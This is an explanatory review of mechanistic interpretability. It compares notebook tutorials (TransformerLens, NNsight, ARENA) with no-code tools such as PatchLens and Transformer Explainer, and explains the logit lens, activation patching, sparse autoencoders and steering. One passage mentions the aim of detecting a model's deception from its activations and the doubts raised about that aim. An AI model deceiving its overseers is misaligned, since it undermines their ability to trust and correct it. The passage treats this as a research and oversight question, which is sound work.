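# No-code tools and tutorials for mechanistic interpretability, compared with notebook work

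## What is mechanistic interpretability, and who can do it today?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a network while it runs, change some of them, and try to work out which parts do what. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

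Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the usual reason for looking inside a model instead of only watching what it writes. Many different algorithms can solve the same task, so correct answers do not reveal which one the model learned. They also hold that someone who has found the parts responsible for a behaviour should be able to say how to change it. Researchers still have to watch what the model does, because they need a good description of a behaviour before they can explain it.

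### One prompt through a transformer

Most current work is on transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser tool of the same name, using the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" as a running example. A competent model continues this prompt with "Rome".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, and other models split it differently. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table it learned in training. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each list has 1,600 numbers.

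These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. Attention reaches backwards only, so the state at "Colosseum" cannot draw on the word "city" further along. Both steps add to what is already there instead of replacing it:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

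Here hₗ is the activation, or list of numbers, at one token position after layer l, aₗ is what attention adds at that layer, and fₗ is what the feed-forward step adds. The activations at one position, from the first layer to the last, form the residual stream, a running state that each layer takes as input and adds to.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the software uses them to pick the next token. The model does the same calculation at every position, so it also predicts what follows "The" and what follows "The Colosseum is", although a chat window doesn't show these predictions. To produce a second new token, the software appends the first, "Rome", to the prompt and runs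 the model again.

The numbers a model computes between its input and output have no obvious meaning. For a ten-token prompt, the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, produces 480 activations made up of 768,000 numbers in total.

### Reading a state with the logit lens

The output step normally runs only after the last layer. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried applying it early, to states in the middle of the network, and found that the results often made sense. This is the logit lens, and Rai and colleagues give its formula:

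LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) · W

LayerNorm rescales the list of numbers, and W is the model's own unembedding matrix. A softmax then gives probabilities, as at the end of an ordinary run. *Week 1*, a tutorial from a graduate course at Northeastern University, illustrates the idea with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The top prediction changes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet" at successive depths. nostalgebraist saw a similar progression in GPT-2. Some very early layers gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right grammatical type, and then the guesses improved, often coming close to the final answer well before the last layer.

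The lens works less well on some models. In the early layers of BLOOM, for example, it often just returns the input token. Later variants such as the "tuned lens" train a small translator for each layer to avoid this problem.

A more basic limit applies to every model. A readable token in the middle of the network is evidence that the state contains something pointing towards that token, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may overwrite it. The model may also rely on information that never appears as a high-ranking token. Rai and colleagues give the example of the prompt "English translation for nourriture is". The model may well register that "nourriture" is French, but the lens is unlikely to show this because it detects only what bears directly on the next word.

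In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to models translating from French to Chinese and saw English words in the middle layers. This could mean that the models translate by way of English. The Northeastern tutorial suggests instead that the unembedding matrix may favour English tokens because the training text was mostly English, or that the pattern may come from how the model splits text into tokens. Even if the middle layers do represent the English words, the lens gives no evidence that the translation depends on them.

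### Changing a state with activation patching

To find out whether an output depends on a state, a researcher has to change the state. Activation patching does this with two prompts and three runs:

1. **Source run.** The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
2. **Target run.** The model processes "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
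3. **Patched target run.** The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one from the source run. The later layers then compute from the altered state.

If the prediction moves towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough, in that setting, to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" onto the last token of "Colosseum" in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the answer changed to "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first in that state and "Paris" only third, so someone who read only the top token would have missed that the state could change the answer to "Paris".

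Researchers usually measure the size of the shift as well as the top-scoring word. Rai and colleagues recommend tracking the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit, because a component that raises both equally doesn't change the difference. They also describe the opposite test, for necessity, in which the researcher disables a component during a run that would otherwise succeed and checks whether the behaviour breaks.

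One patch supports a claim about only one layer, one position and one pair of prompts. Researchers therefore rely on sweeps, which repeat the intervention over many layers, positions and prompts. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers, so sweeping every layer and position of a ten-token prompt takes 1,260 patched runs for each pair of prompts.

### Features, graphs and steering

Patching moves a whole activation at once, but much recent work tries to break activations into features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that seems to stand for one concept, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers also use the word for the concept itself, which confuses what a model represents with where it represents it.

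A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites each activation h as a combination of a few features out of many. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, f lists how strongly each feature is active, and λ sets the size of the penalty for using many features at once. Different settings yield coarser or finer features, and Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true list.

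An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features are estimated to have influenced other features and the output on one prompt. It belongs to a family of methods called circuit tracing. According to Nakauchi (2026), *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models*, these methods represent the model as a graph of computations and search for the part that contributes most to the output under study.

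Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a feature or another direction in its activations as it runs. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas model editing, which Nakauchi discusses alongside steering, changes them permanently.

### What keeps people out

All of these methods need access to a model's internal states. Commercial services generally sell a model's outputs but keep its activations private, so outsiders work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Even with these models, a newcomer faces three barriers, and removing one does little to reduce the others.

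Writing code is the most visible barrier. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows a small intervention on Llama-3.1-8B that sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10, which flips the model's completion of "The truth is the" from "truth" to "lie". The intervention takes six lines in plain PyTorch, the standard Python toolkit for neural networks, and three in the paper's own library, NNsight. The shorter version helps programmers, but the user still has to know what the model's internal modules are called and how to pick out the last token of an array. TransformerLens, the other widely used library, requires similar knowledge. Combining tools adds further work, and *MURANO* (2026) lists reconciling data formats and the names that different systems give to the same part of a model. Nakauchi judges that maturing tools have gradually lowered the expertise required, which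 is fair, though many of the tools in that survey are Python libraries.

Computing power is a barrier even for people who program well. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes of memory just to load, and a 530-billion-parameter model needs about a terabyte, spread over many processors. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing earns 25%. More capable open models were available by then, so they suspect that engineering and infrastructure limited researchers. The survey figures are from 2024, and models have changed a great deal since.

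Their solution was the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large models loaded and runs experiments that users send in over the internet. According to NDIF, the US National Science Foundation funds the service, and a team at Northeastern University develops it using computing capacity at the University of Illinois. Users don't need their own hardware to run the models, but someone still has to write the experiment or build an interface that generates it for them.

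Not knowing how to design an experiment is the easiest barrier to overlook. The logit lens works best when the prompt has a single predictable next token, which rules out most naturally written text. If a prompt ends at a sentence boundary, the model predicts punctuation, and a stray space at the end changes the prediction. Patching is more demanding because it needs two prompts that differ as little as possible but lead to different answers, each one token long. The results are also hard to interpret. When a patch changes nothing, a beginner has no way to tell whether the result is informative or the prompts were badly chosen.

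Lincroft and colleagues report on a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, none of whom had a background in machine learning research. Of the ten who finished the exercise, nine found signs of something interesting on their own prompts. They had much more trouble turning a single observation into an experiment that could support a general claim. Thirteen students from one discipline are a small sample, but a faster computer or a simpler programming library would not have solved this problem.

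### Who wants access, and for what

People outside the field want to use these methods for quite different purposes. Many want to learn how the systems they use every day work. For a later study of their tool, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people with no formal background in AI and at least a moderate interest in it. Of the 61 whose answers they analysed, 52 used generative AI at least several times a week, and 51 had never attended any training about it. Learners like these benefit a lot from a rough but correct picture, in which the model predicts one token at a time using only the prompt and the parameters it learned in training.

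Scholars in other fields want to investigate their own questions about models. One philosopher in the workshop looked for gender stereotypes in a model's middle layers by giving it word pairs such as "actor: actress" and then "pilot" to complete. Another looked for signs of rhyme. A spring 2026 course at Northeastern University (2026) builds each research team around a doctoral student from outside computer science, on the grounds that interpretability research has often neglected the concepts of other fields. The other team members are computer science or machine learning students, and the course prerequisites include linear algebra, deep learning, Python and PyTorch. Philosophers also want to examine the vocabulary of interpretability, including the term "feature".

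Policy workers, interested citizens and others concerned with AI oversight mostly need to judge other people's claims. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how researchers used activation patching to locate where LLaMA-2 represents truth. One hope for the field is to detect deception from a model's internal states, but Williams and colleagues argue that this depends on what counts as deception and on whether models have the states that lying requires. An official who hears that a company can detect dishonesty from a model's activations would want to know whether the evidence came from observing the activations or from changing them. It is hard to say how well these people could use the tools themselves, since neither the workshop nor the later study set out to recruit them.

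Whatever their purpose, non-specialists have to choose between a notebook and a no-code interface. A notebook combines text, runnable code and results in one document, and its users can run any experiment they can program, including sweeps. A no-code interface, such as PatchLens or the feature-browsing site Neuronpedia, lets anyone who can type a prompt immediately run the few experiments its designers built in, but no others.

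## How do notebook tutorials teach it, and where do newcomers get stuck?

The established way to learn mechanistic interpretability is to work in a Python notebook built on TransformerLens or NNsight. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried to do research on his own. In the library's introduction, *Transformer Lens*, he recalls being frustrated that the open-source software of the time was excellent for using and training models but offered little for examining their internals. He took much of the inspiration for the core features from Garcon, an Anthropic tool, and tried to keep the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result as small as possible.

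Nanda also wanted to open the field to people outside industry labs. He pointed out that many open problems need only a small model and a Colab notebook, which opens in a browser and runs on Google's computers. But he had in mind people who could already program and lacked a large company's infrastructure.

### Learning from a demo notebook

The library's *Getting Started* page sends newcomers to the main demo, then to a worked analysis or a recording of Nanda doing research. It points people new to transformers to a tutorial on coding GPT-2 from scratch.

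An early version of the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The learner loads the model, runs a sentence through it, saves every activation and draws a picture of where the model's attention goes. In the first intervention, the learner switches off one attention head, one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention step. This raises the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, from 3.999 to 4.117. The explanation refers to head 7, but the code switches off head 8. This mismatch might puzzle a beginner for some time, though an experienced reader would ignore it.

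The notebook then moves straight on to activation patching. In one prompt John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the right continuation is "John". In the other prompt John does the giving, and the answer becomes "Mary". The learner measures the "John" logit minus the "Mary" logit, which is 4.276 on the first prompt and −2.738 on the second. A double loop copies activations from the first run into the second at every layer and position, about 200 patched runs in all, and scores each one:

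score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. "Clean" refers to the first prompt and "corrupted" to the second, so a score of 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the answer "John". The heatmap shows that the useful information stays at the repeated name until layers 7 and 8, where attention heads move it to the last token. A learner who finishes this notebook has already run a sweep, though only on one pair of prompts.

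To change an activation in TransformerLens, the learner writes a "hook", a function that receives the activation at a chosen point in the model and returns a replacement. According to the notebook, hooks stay attached to the model until they are removed. A hook that crashes partway through can stay attached and alter later runs, and a beginner may mistake the altered output for a finding.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NNsight as an extension of PyTorch so that people who know PyTorch have less new syntax to learn. The user writes an experiment inside a block of code, and the library records the steps and runs them together, either on the user's machine or on NDIF's servers. This takes some getting used to, because the user can only look at results that the code has explicitly saved.

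Tutorials also go out of date. TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, introduced a new way of loading models that supports 48 architectures, whereas the previous version began with about two dozen model families. Larson (2026), the library's main maintainer, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the old method still works but that he intends to remove it in the next major version. The old method also adjusts a model's weights as it loads them, while the new one does so only if the user asks. Someone who follows an older tutorial with the new loader may therefore see intermediate numbers that differ from the printed ones, even if they have made no mistake.

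### What a first exercise asks of a learner

The logit lens is usually the first technique in these tutorials, since it needs only one prompt and changes nothing in the model. A minimal version in NNsight, adapted from an unsigned sheet of code examples called *Logit Lens*, looks like this:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

model = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2")
guesses = []

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
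    for block in model.transformer.h:
        state = block.output[0]
        scores = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(state))
        guesses.append(scores[0, -1].argmax().save())

for depth, token in enumerate(guesses):
    print(depth, model.tokenizer.decode(token.item()))
```

The program prints the top-ranked token at the last position after each of GPT-2's 12 layers. Apart from ordinary Python, such as loops, lists and indented blocks, a reader has to recognise several things that the code doesn't explain:

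| Code | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|
| `model.transformer.h` | This is GPT-2's name for its stack of layers. In Llama models the same thing is `model.model.layers`, so the code fails if the learner changes only the model's name. |
| `block.output[0]` | A layer returns a package of values, and the residual stream is the first of them. |
| `ln_f` and `lm_head` | These are the final normalisation and the unembedding, which the logit lens applies early. |
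| `scores[0, -1]` | The scores form a three-dimensional array, arranged by prompt, position and vocabulary entry. This picks the first prompt and the last position. |
| `.save()` | NNsight keeps a value after the run only if the code asks for it. |

The two zeros mean different things, and newcomers get stuck on details like this. Some mistakes also produce no error message. If the learner leaves out `ln_f`, the program still runs and prints a word for every layer, but the words aren't computed with the logit lens formula.

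COAI Research's *Tutorial 1* covers the same technique on a small Llama model. It is rated "Beginner" and should take one to two hours. According to its announcement, the one-hour talk *Mechanistic interpretability demo* covers the subject in 50 lines of code or less, but attendees should already know what the residual stream is, how attention and feed-forward layers work and how logits become predictions. Materials like these are for beginners who are new to interpretability but can already read code.

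### ARENA

The best-known course of this kind is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, founded by Callum McDougall. It runs in person in London for four to five weeks, and its exercises and solutions are free online. According to the post *How ARENA course material gets made*, the course writer picks a concrete piece of research, replicates it, and turns the replication into exercises. Students therefore rebuild published results step by step. The exercises on the John-and-Mary task are meant to show them what exploratory analysis of a transformer looks like.

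In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) describes working through the material alone in August 2026. Its five chapters at the time covered fundamentals, transformer interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations of language models and "alignment science". The interpretability chapter was the largest, with 12 sets of exercises. Learners first build a transformer from scratch, then learn to use TransformerLens, and can then choose among topics such as steering, sparse autoencoders and a model trained on the board game Othello. Another organisation, BlueDot Impact, lists these exercises in its *Unit 2*, with the transformer and TransformerLens sets among the core resources and later sets, such as the John-and-Mary task, marked as optional.

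Kaieda advises that before starting the interpretability chapter, a learner needs Python, enough linear algebra to explain what a matrix product does, and practice with PyTorch's tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays that store a model's numbers. It also helps to know einsum and einops, two compact notations for combining and rearranging these arrays. Kaieda could follow the mathematics but kept losing track of what each array dimension represented, and blames this for most of the stalls in the exercises. Installation also caused trouble because two of the packages for the sparse autoencoder exercises were missing from Kaieda's computer. The Colab versions avoid most of the setup.

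Other self-taught learners report similar snags. In a post also called *Transformer Lens*, a blogger who had done little work in Python describes unexpected difficulty setting up the project and its dependencies before a tutorial on building a transformer. The blogger still judged the barriers low "for any software engineer", but that judgment doesn't cover newcomers from other backgrounds. An earlier self-studier's log, *ARENA learning experience*, records 42.7 hours in total, including 8.7 on the fundamentals, even though the writer skipped one exercise there as too advanced to be necessary.

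ARENA's reports on each of its in-person courses give the most complete account of outcomes. The eighth course ran in May and June 2026. ARENA received 571 applications, selected participants using a coding test and interviews, and had 26 participants at the end. Twelve of them held or were working towards a doctorate, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. The organisers say the course isn't for people at true entry level.

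One week of the ARENA course covered interpretability. Participants rated their competence in it at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and about 6.4 after. Their confidence in identifying circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task, rose from 4.3 to 7.9. Ratings rose more in the previous course, which had 29 participants in January and February 2026, from 3.7 to 7.0 for interpretability and from 4.2 to 8.7 for circuits.

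It was the most popular week of the eighth course, the favourite of nine of the 26 participants. Several found it more intense than the other weeks, and some said that they and others had got only about halfway through the material. On average, participants estimated that they would have needed 2.4 weeks to reach the same level alone, compared with 3.2 weeks in the seventh course. One participant valued the course less for speed than for the structure and motivation to learn the material at all.

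These figures suggest that people who can program make quick progress with good exercises and a teaching assistant nearby. However, the figures are self-ratings, and the reports don't compare them with a skills test or with a group that studied another way. They also don't show how people who failed the coding test or never thought of applying would do. Part-time courses help people who can't interrupt their work or studies, or be away from their families for months. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, for example, describes a 14-week part-time programme, but it too is meant for skilled engineers and researchers.

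### What experienced users ask for

Even specialists would like some of this to be simpler. In May and June 2025, Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany tested eDIF, a European counterpart of NDIF that runs NNsight experiments on shared computers. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (*eDIF*, 2025) chose 16 researchers from 29 applicants, partly for their expertise in interpretability. The researchers received one notebook on connecting to the service and others that worked through two examples, one on gender bias in a model's outputs and one on a "protective instinct" in its neurons.

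The users who gave feedback were generally satisfied, rating onboarding and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5 and the intuitiveness of the framework at 4.0. Many of their complaints were about activation downloads that sometimes took up to 30 minutes and a server that occasionally froze. They also asked for clearer code examples for different kinds of model, ready-made functions for routine steps such as extracting activations, and visualizations like those on Neuronpedia. Much of what slows novices down evidently annoys experts too, even though they know how to work around it.

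Everyone who answered gave no-code features 5 out of 5 for their potential to help students, non-technical colleagues and collaborators from other fields. But they gave the features' overall relevance an average of 4, and some worried that hiding the complexity would make results less transparent and harder to reproduce or interpret.

Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that participation in the feedback was low. About half of the users estimated time savings of 10–30%, another 33% estimated 30–50%, and one person reported more than 50%, which would fit a group of six. The unanimous score is experts' prediction about other people, and it needs checking against how non-specialists do when they try the techniques.

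### Thirteen philosophers and a notebook

The workshop for philosophy graduate students is one of the few times researchers have observed newcomers learning from a notebook tutorial. Lincroft and colleagues ran it before designing PatchLens, to test whether non-specialists could apply an interpretability technique to their own questions. Most of the 13 students had encountered language models only as users, and first learned about transformers at the summer school that hosted the workshop. They worked through a notebook tutorial on the logit lens, running Llama-3.1-8B on NDIF's servers, and then explored a question they had chosen. The researchers collected surveys and took field notes.

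Nearly everyone who finished found something of interest. The student looking for gender stereotypes found that several layers ranked "steward" highly as the partner of "pilot", before "co", presumably the start of "copilot", came top in the last one. The result is intriguing but hard to interpret, because "steward" might be the beginning of "stewardess", or the model might have been listing jobs on an aircraft. To find out, the student would have had to try many occupations, reverse the order of the pairs, and decide beforehand what would count as a stereotype. The student remained unsure how to "draw firm conclusions about general trends" from the lens output.

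Another student tested for rhyme with a prompt based on "roses are red". The first attempt failed because a more common word that didn't rhyme ranked highest. After the student revised the prompt, near-rhymes that weren't English words, such as "aroo", appeared in the middle layers before the model settled on a proper rhyme. The student learned by trial and error that the lens needs a prompt with one predictable next token.

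The usual display of logit lens results was itself an obstacle. It is a heatmap, a coloured grid with layers along one axis and token positions along the other. Ten of the 13 students described themselves as "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heatmaps, and students had trouble connecting the grid with the residual stream it was meant to represent. Several asked for a more direct display that would let them follow the prediction token by token.

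The students were also confused that a language model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, not only at the end. An unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session, and one student called it "really, really helpful". Several students doubted that the technique was relevant to their own questions, because the workshop used a base model, which only continues text, and they were interested in assistants that answer at length.

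Many of the students' reactions were quite sophisticated. One described the logit lens as "only a partial view", and another said that it only pointed to interesting behaviour. When asked what they would want in a tool, several described a way to test whether the model uses the information that the lens reveals, though nobody had suggested this to them. The tutorial hadn't covered activation patching, which serves this purpose. Lincroft and colleagues included patching in PatchLens for this reason.

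Most students said they now understood more about how language models generate text, but only some became more confident in explaining it. Confidence fell among those who had started out most confident, including one with a computer science background who reported understanding "a lot less". Lincroft and colleagues regard this as a healthy correction, since the same students were making competent observations. That may well be right, but the most confident students also had the most room to fall. More troublingly, the output did not help several students judge the logit lens. They either declined to give an opinion of interpretability techniques or said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the facilitators.

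### Was experiment design the real barrier?

Lincroft and colleagues conclude that students struggled with experiment design rather than the technique itself, since they wrote single prompts without much trouble but had difficulty going beyond them. One student generated many variants but couldn't look at all the graphs, and asked for a tool that would separate running the technique from managing its results. Code was no longer the problem at that stage. The finding fits a 1998 review of learning from computer simulations, cited by Lincroft and colleagues, in which Ton de Jong and Wouter van Joolingen listed forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting data among learners' main difficulties.

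However, the workshop's results don't fully separate difficulty with designing experiments from difficulty with programming. The researchers report that students had to read function signatures and chain Python commands together in the notebook even when their question was simple. Running a planned series of prompts generally takes more code than running one, so the notebook could have caused some of the students' difficulty in generalising. A comparison group of philosophers using a no-code interface, or of programmers with no training in interpretability, would have helped separate the two, but the workshop had neither.

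It is also unclear how far the result extends to other non-specialists. Philosophers are good at posing conceptual questions but may have had little practice in running experiments, so psychologists or biologists might have got stuck at a different point. Policy workers might have found the questions harder to formulate. Lincroft and colleagues treat the workshop as a guide to what a tool should do, and a sample of 13 people from one summer school can support little more than that.

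### Clicking first and coding later

Neural Mechanics, the graduate course at Northeastern University that builds research teams around doctoral students from other fields, starts with a no-code tool and moves to notebooks later. The first exercise uses a web page, the NDIF Logit Lens Workbench. Students enter a few French words with their Chinese translations, leave the last translation blank, and note the layers at which English and then Chinese words appear. They thus reproduce the finding by Wendler and colleagues in their first week, before writing any code.

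Students then have a model finish the pun "I used to be a banker, but I lost", first on its own and then after two other puns about people's former jobs. The model might predict "my job" or "money" without the earlier puns and "interest" with them. Students look for the layer where "interest" emerges, check whether the earlier puns affect the middle layers or only the last ones, and repeat the test on models of different sizes. An optional Colab notebook at the end implements the logit lens for those who want to see how it works.

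Much of the week is spent on designing experiments, which is where the philosophers got stuck. Students return to the English words in the middle layers and must design experiments to distinguish translation by way of English from each of two rival explanations, a biased unembedding matrix and the splitting of text into tokens. For each experiment, they say what they would measure, which controls they would need and what result would convince them. Each team also presents a research question in five minutes for the class to criticise, then spends the following week checking whether the project is feasible.

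The course returns to these questions with systematic evaluation in week 3, causal interventions in week 5 and validation methods in weeks 6 and 7. Starting with a point-and-click tool lets students debate results on the first day, though Python and PyTorch are still prerequisites. This order seems sensible, because students can practise designing experiments before they have to deal with indexing errors or missing packages. Testing whether it works better than starting in a notebook would require two similar classes, one taught in each order, and a final task in which students plan their own experiment.

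## What kinds of no-code tools exist, and where does the model run?

The Northeastern students start with a web page, one of a growing number of no-code tools. These tools differ most in what they let users do. Some only show a model processing text that the designers chose. Others accept the user's own text, and a few also let the user change activations while the model runs, which patching requires.

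A no-code tool's features depend a lot on which computer runs the model. A browser on an ordinary laptop can run a small model on anything a visitor types. A large model needs expensive hardware, which someone has to keep paying for unless the designers run the model once and publish the results.

### Earlier tools for simpler networks

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces these tools back to TensorFlow Playground and ConvNetJS, where people adjusted the settings of a very small network and saw what happened. In 2014 the researcher Chris Olah published blog posts with interactive graphics, and the machine learning journal Distill later specialised in such articles. Readers mostly followed a fixed storyline and had little freedom to try their own inputs.

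CNN Explainer came next, for networks that recognise images. It could show intermediate results as pictures, but a transformer's activations are lists of numbers with no natural visual form. Brendan Bycroft's LLM Visualization (2023) displays them in a 3D model of a tiny GPT, where visitors can zoom in on every matrix multiplication. Visitors can't change the prompt, and Cho and colleagues think that so much mathematics at once may overwhelm beginners. AInauten's *LLM-Visualized* (2026) describes a newer tool in this style, from March 2026, that displays real activations from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters).

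### A small model inside the browser

Transformer Explainer, built mainly at Georgia Tech, runs GPT-2 Small live on the visitor's device. The developers converted the model from PyTorch to ONNX, a format that browser software can run, and split the file into chunks that can download in parallel. The browser keeps a copy, so returning visitors don't have to download it again. Five example prompts come with stored results for people on slow connections.

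This works because GPT-2 Small takes up only about 250 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Visitors supply the computing power, so each extra user costs the developers very little. Cho and colleagues report more than 490,000 users so far.

The main view is a flow diagram based on Sankey diagrams, which engineers use to show how energy or materials move through a system. Each token enters on the left as a bar, and a coloured band carries it through the model to the next-token probabilities on the right. The band's width reflects how many numbers the model uses at that point. Inside attention, the band splits into a query (what information is relevant to the token), a key (what other tokens' queries are matched against) and a value (the information the token passes on). The diagram shows only one layer and one attention head at a time to stay readable, and users flip through the heads like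 a stack of cards.

The mathematics stays hidden until someone clicks on a component. Clicking on the probabilities, for example, opens a view that starts with the logits, divides them by a "temperature" the user has set, drops the unlikely tokens and applies the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum covers the remaining tokens. In one example, the top candidate's probability is 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a high one. Moving the slider shows users that temperature, often described as a creativity setting, only makes the probabilities more or less even.

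The tool's first release showed only the first head of the first layer, and instructors told the developers that this left the idea of many heads and layers abstract. The developers made all the heads and layers available, then asked 145 people to compare the tool with a blog post. Most preferred the tool, but its ratings for ease of use and ease of understanding could have been better, and some people wanted more help getting started. So the developers added a step-by-step guide, a 20-page text card that starts by explaining that the model writes one token at a time. Each page highlights the relevant part of the diagram and shows what the user can click. Clicking on a part of the diagram also opens the page that explains it.

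Users can change the prompt and the sampling settings but not the activations. A browser tool could let them edit activations too, since these are already on the user's machine, but the designers wanted to teach the architecture. They also drew the residual connections, which create the residual stream, as thin lines because instructors warned that such details could overwhelm beginners. That is reasonable for a first lesson, but someone who goes on to the logit lens will need to know about the residual stream.

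### Results computed in advance

A designer can run a model beforehand and store the results, so that it doesn't have to run for each visitor. Kasner and Dušek (2026) did this in *AnimatedLLM* with hand-picked prompts. They recorded how each model split the text into tokens and the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens, and saved both as JSON, a plain-text data format. The browser plays this data back as an animation that users can pause or step through.

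The models include GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3. The browser only reads a file, so the size of the original model doesn't matter to the visitor. Two of the four views show text generation, in simple and detailed versions, and the other two show how training compares the model's prediction with the token that came next. The interface and its examples are available in English, Czech, French, Ukrainian and Chinese, so a teacher can show how a model splits up text differently across languages. Kasner and Dušek tried early versions with high-school students at outreach events and report generally positive feedback, but they didn't measure what the students learned.

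Designers can store interventions in the same way. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) is an interactive Google article on Patchscopes, a method related to activation patching. Patchscopes copies an activation into a second prompt that gets the model to describe it in words. In the opening example, the source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales". The second prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends in a placeholder, x. The researchers save the activation at "Wales" from one layer of a 40-layer model and put it in place of x, and the model then writes a description. Repeating this for every layer shows the layer by which the model has identified the right Diana. For most names, this happens before layer 20.

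Another case study uses two-part questions, such as "What is the largest city in sushi's country of origin?" The model could answer each part separately but failed on the combined question. Copying an activation from the end of the question back to an earlier token corrected some answers, and readers can use a grid to explore which pairs of layers worked.

Readers therefore see real interventions, but can choose only from those the researchers ran. With 40 source layers and 40 target layers, a complete grid takes 1,600 runs per question. A research team can store the results for a few dozen questions, but not for every question a reader might type.

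### A large model on a shared server

To let people run their own experiments on a large model, designers have to keep one loaded on a server. NDIF does this for many users at once. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how it handles an experiment:

1. The user's computer records the experiment without running it. The record is a graph of operations that sets out which activations to read, what to calculate from them, and where to write the result back into the model.
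2. The NNsight library turns this graph into JSON and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF passes it to the machines that already hold the requested model. Llama-3.1-405B is spread over many processors, and each of them receives the whole graph but holds only a slice of the parameters.
4. The machines run the model and carry out the user's operations at the right points.
5. NDIF stores the values the user asked to keep and notifies the user's computer, which collects them.

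Keeping the model loaded avoids most of the waiting. On the researchers' own hardware, NNsight took about six seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B but only a third of a second to patch a batch of 32 prompts. Loading time grows roughly with model size, while sending an experiment to NDIF adds about the same delay for any model, so in their tests the remote service was faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Delays matter even more in a point-and-click tool than in a notebook, because few people will keep using the tool if each click takes minutes.

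The graph also makes sharing a model safer. Garcon, the Anthropic tool that inspired TransformerLens, lets researchers run any code inside the model's process, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF accepts only recorded operations and applies them to one user's run, so one person's patch doesn't affect anyone else's results.

Public money pays for most of this. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern for the project. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, NDIF also draws on a national programme that shares AI computing with researchers. Access is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the publicly funded hardware. A policy worker in Brussels or a curious retiree may not qualify.

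NDIF's no-code interface is Workbench, which hosts the logit lens page from the Northeastern course. NDIF (2025) opened it as a public beta in October and said users could explore a 405-billion-parameter model without code. PatchLens, which adds patching, uses the same servers and offers models from GPT-2 up to Llama-3.1-405B.

A server can also be much smaller. In July 2026, a hobbyist's post titled *I built a web tool to see and edit what an AI thinks before it answers* announced a site built in 48 hours. The site runs small models on rented processors and lets visitors edit the models' internal states. For example, inserting "fire" into the middle layers during a prompt about the ocean moves the answer towards heat. The builder presumably pays the rent, which makes a large model or audience hard to afford.

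*ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026) is a walkthrough of a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. The model runs on a server at the hosting company Hugging Face and the browser only draws the results, although Lincroft and colleagues group it with the tools that run in the browser. Visitors can upload their own images and use a version of the logit lens that shows image labels instead of words.

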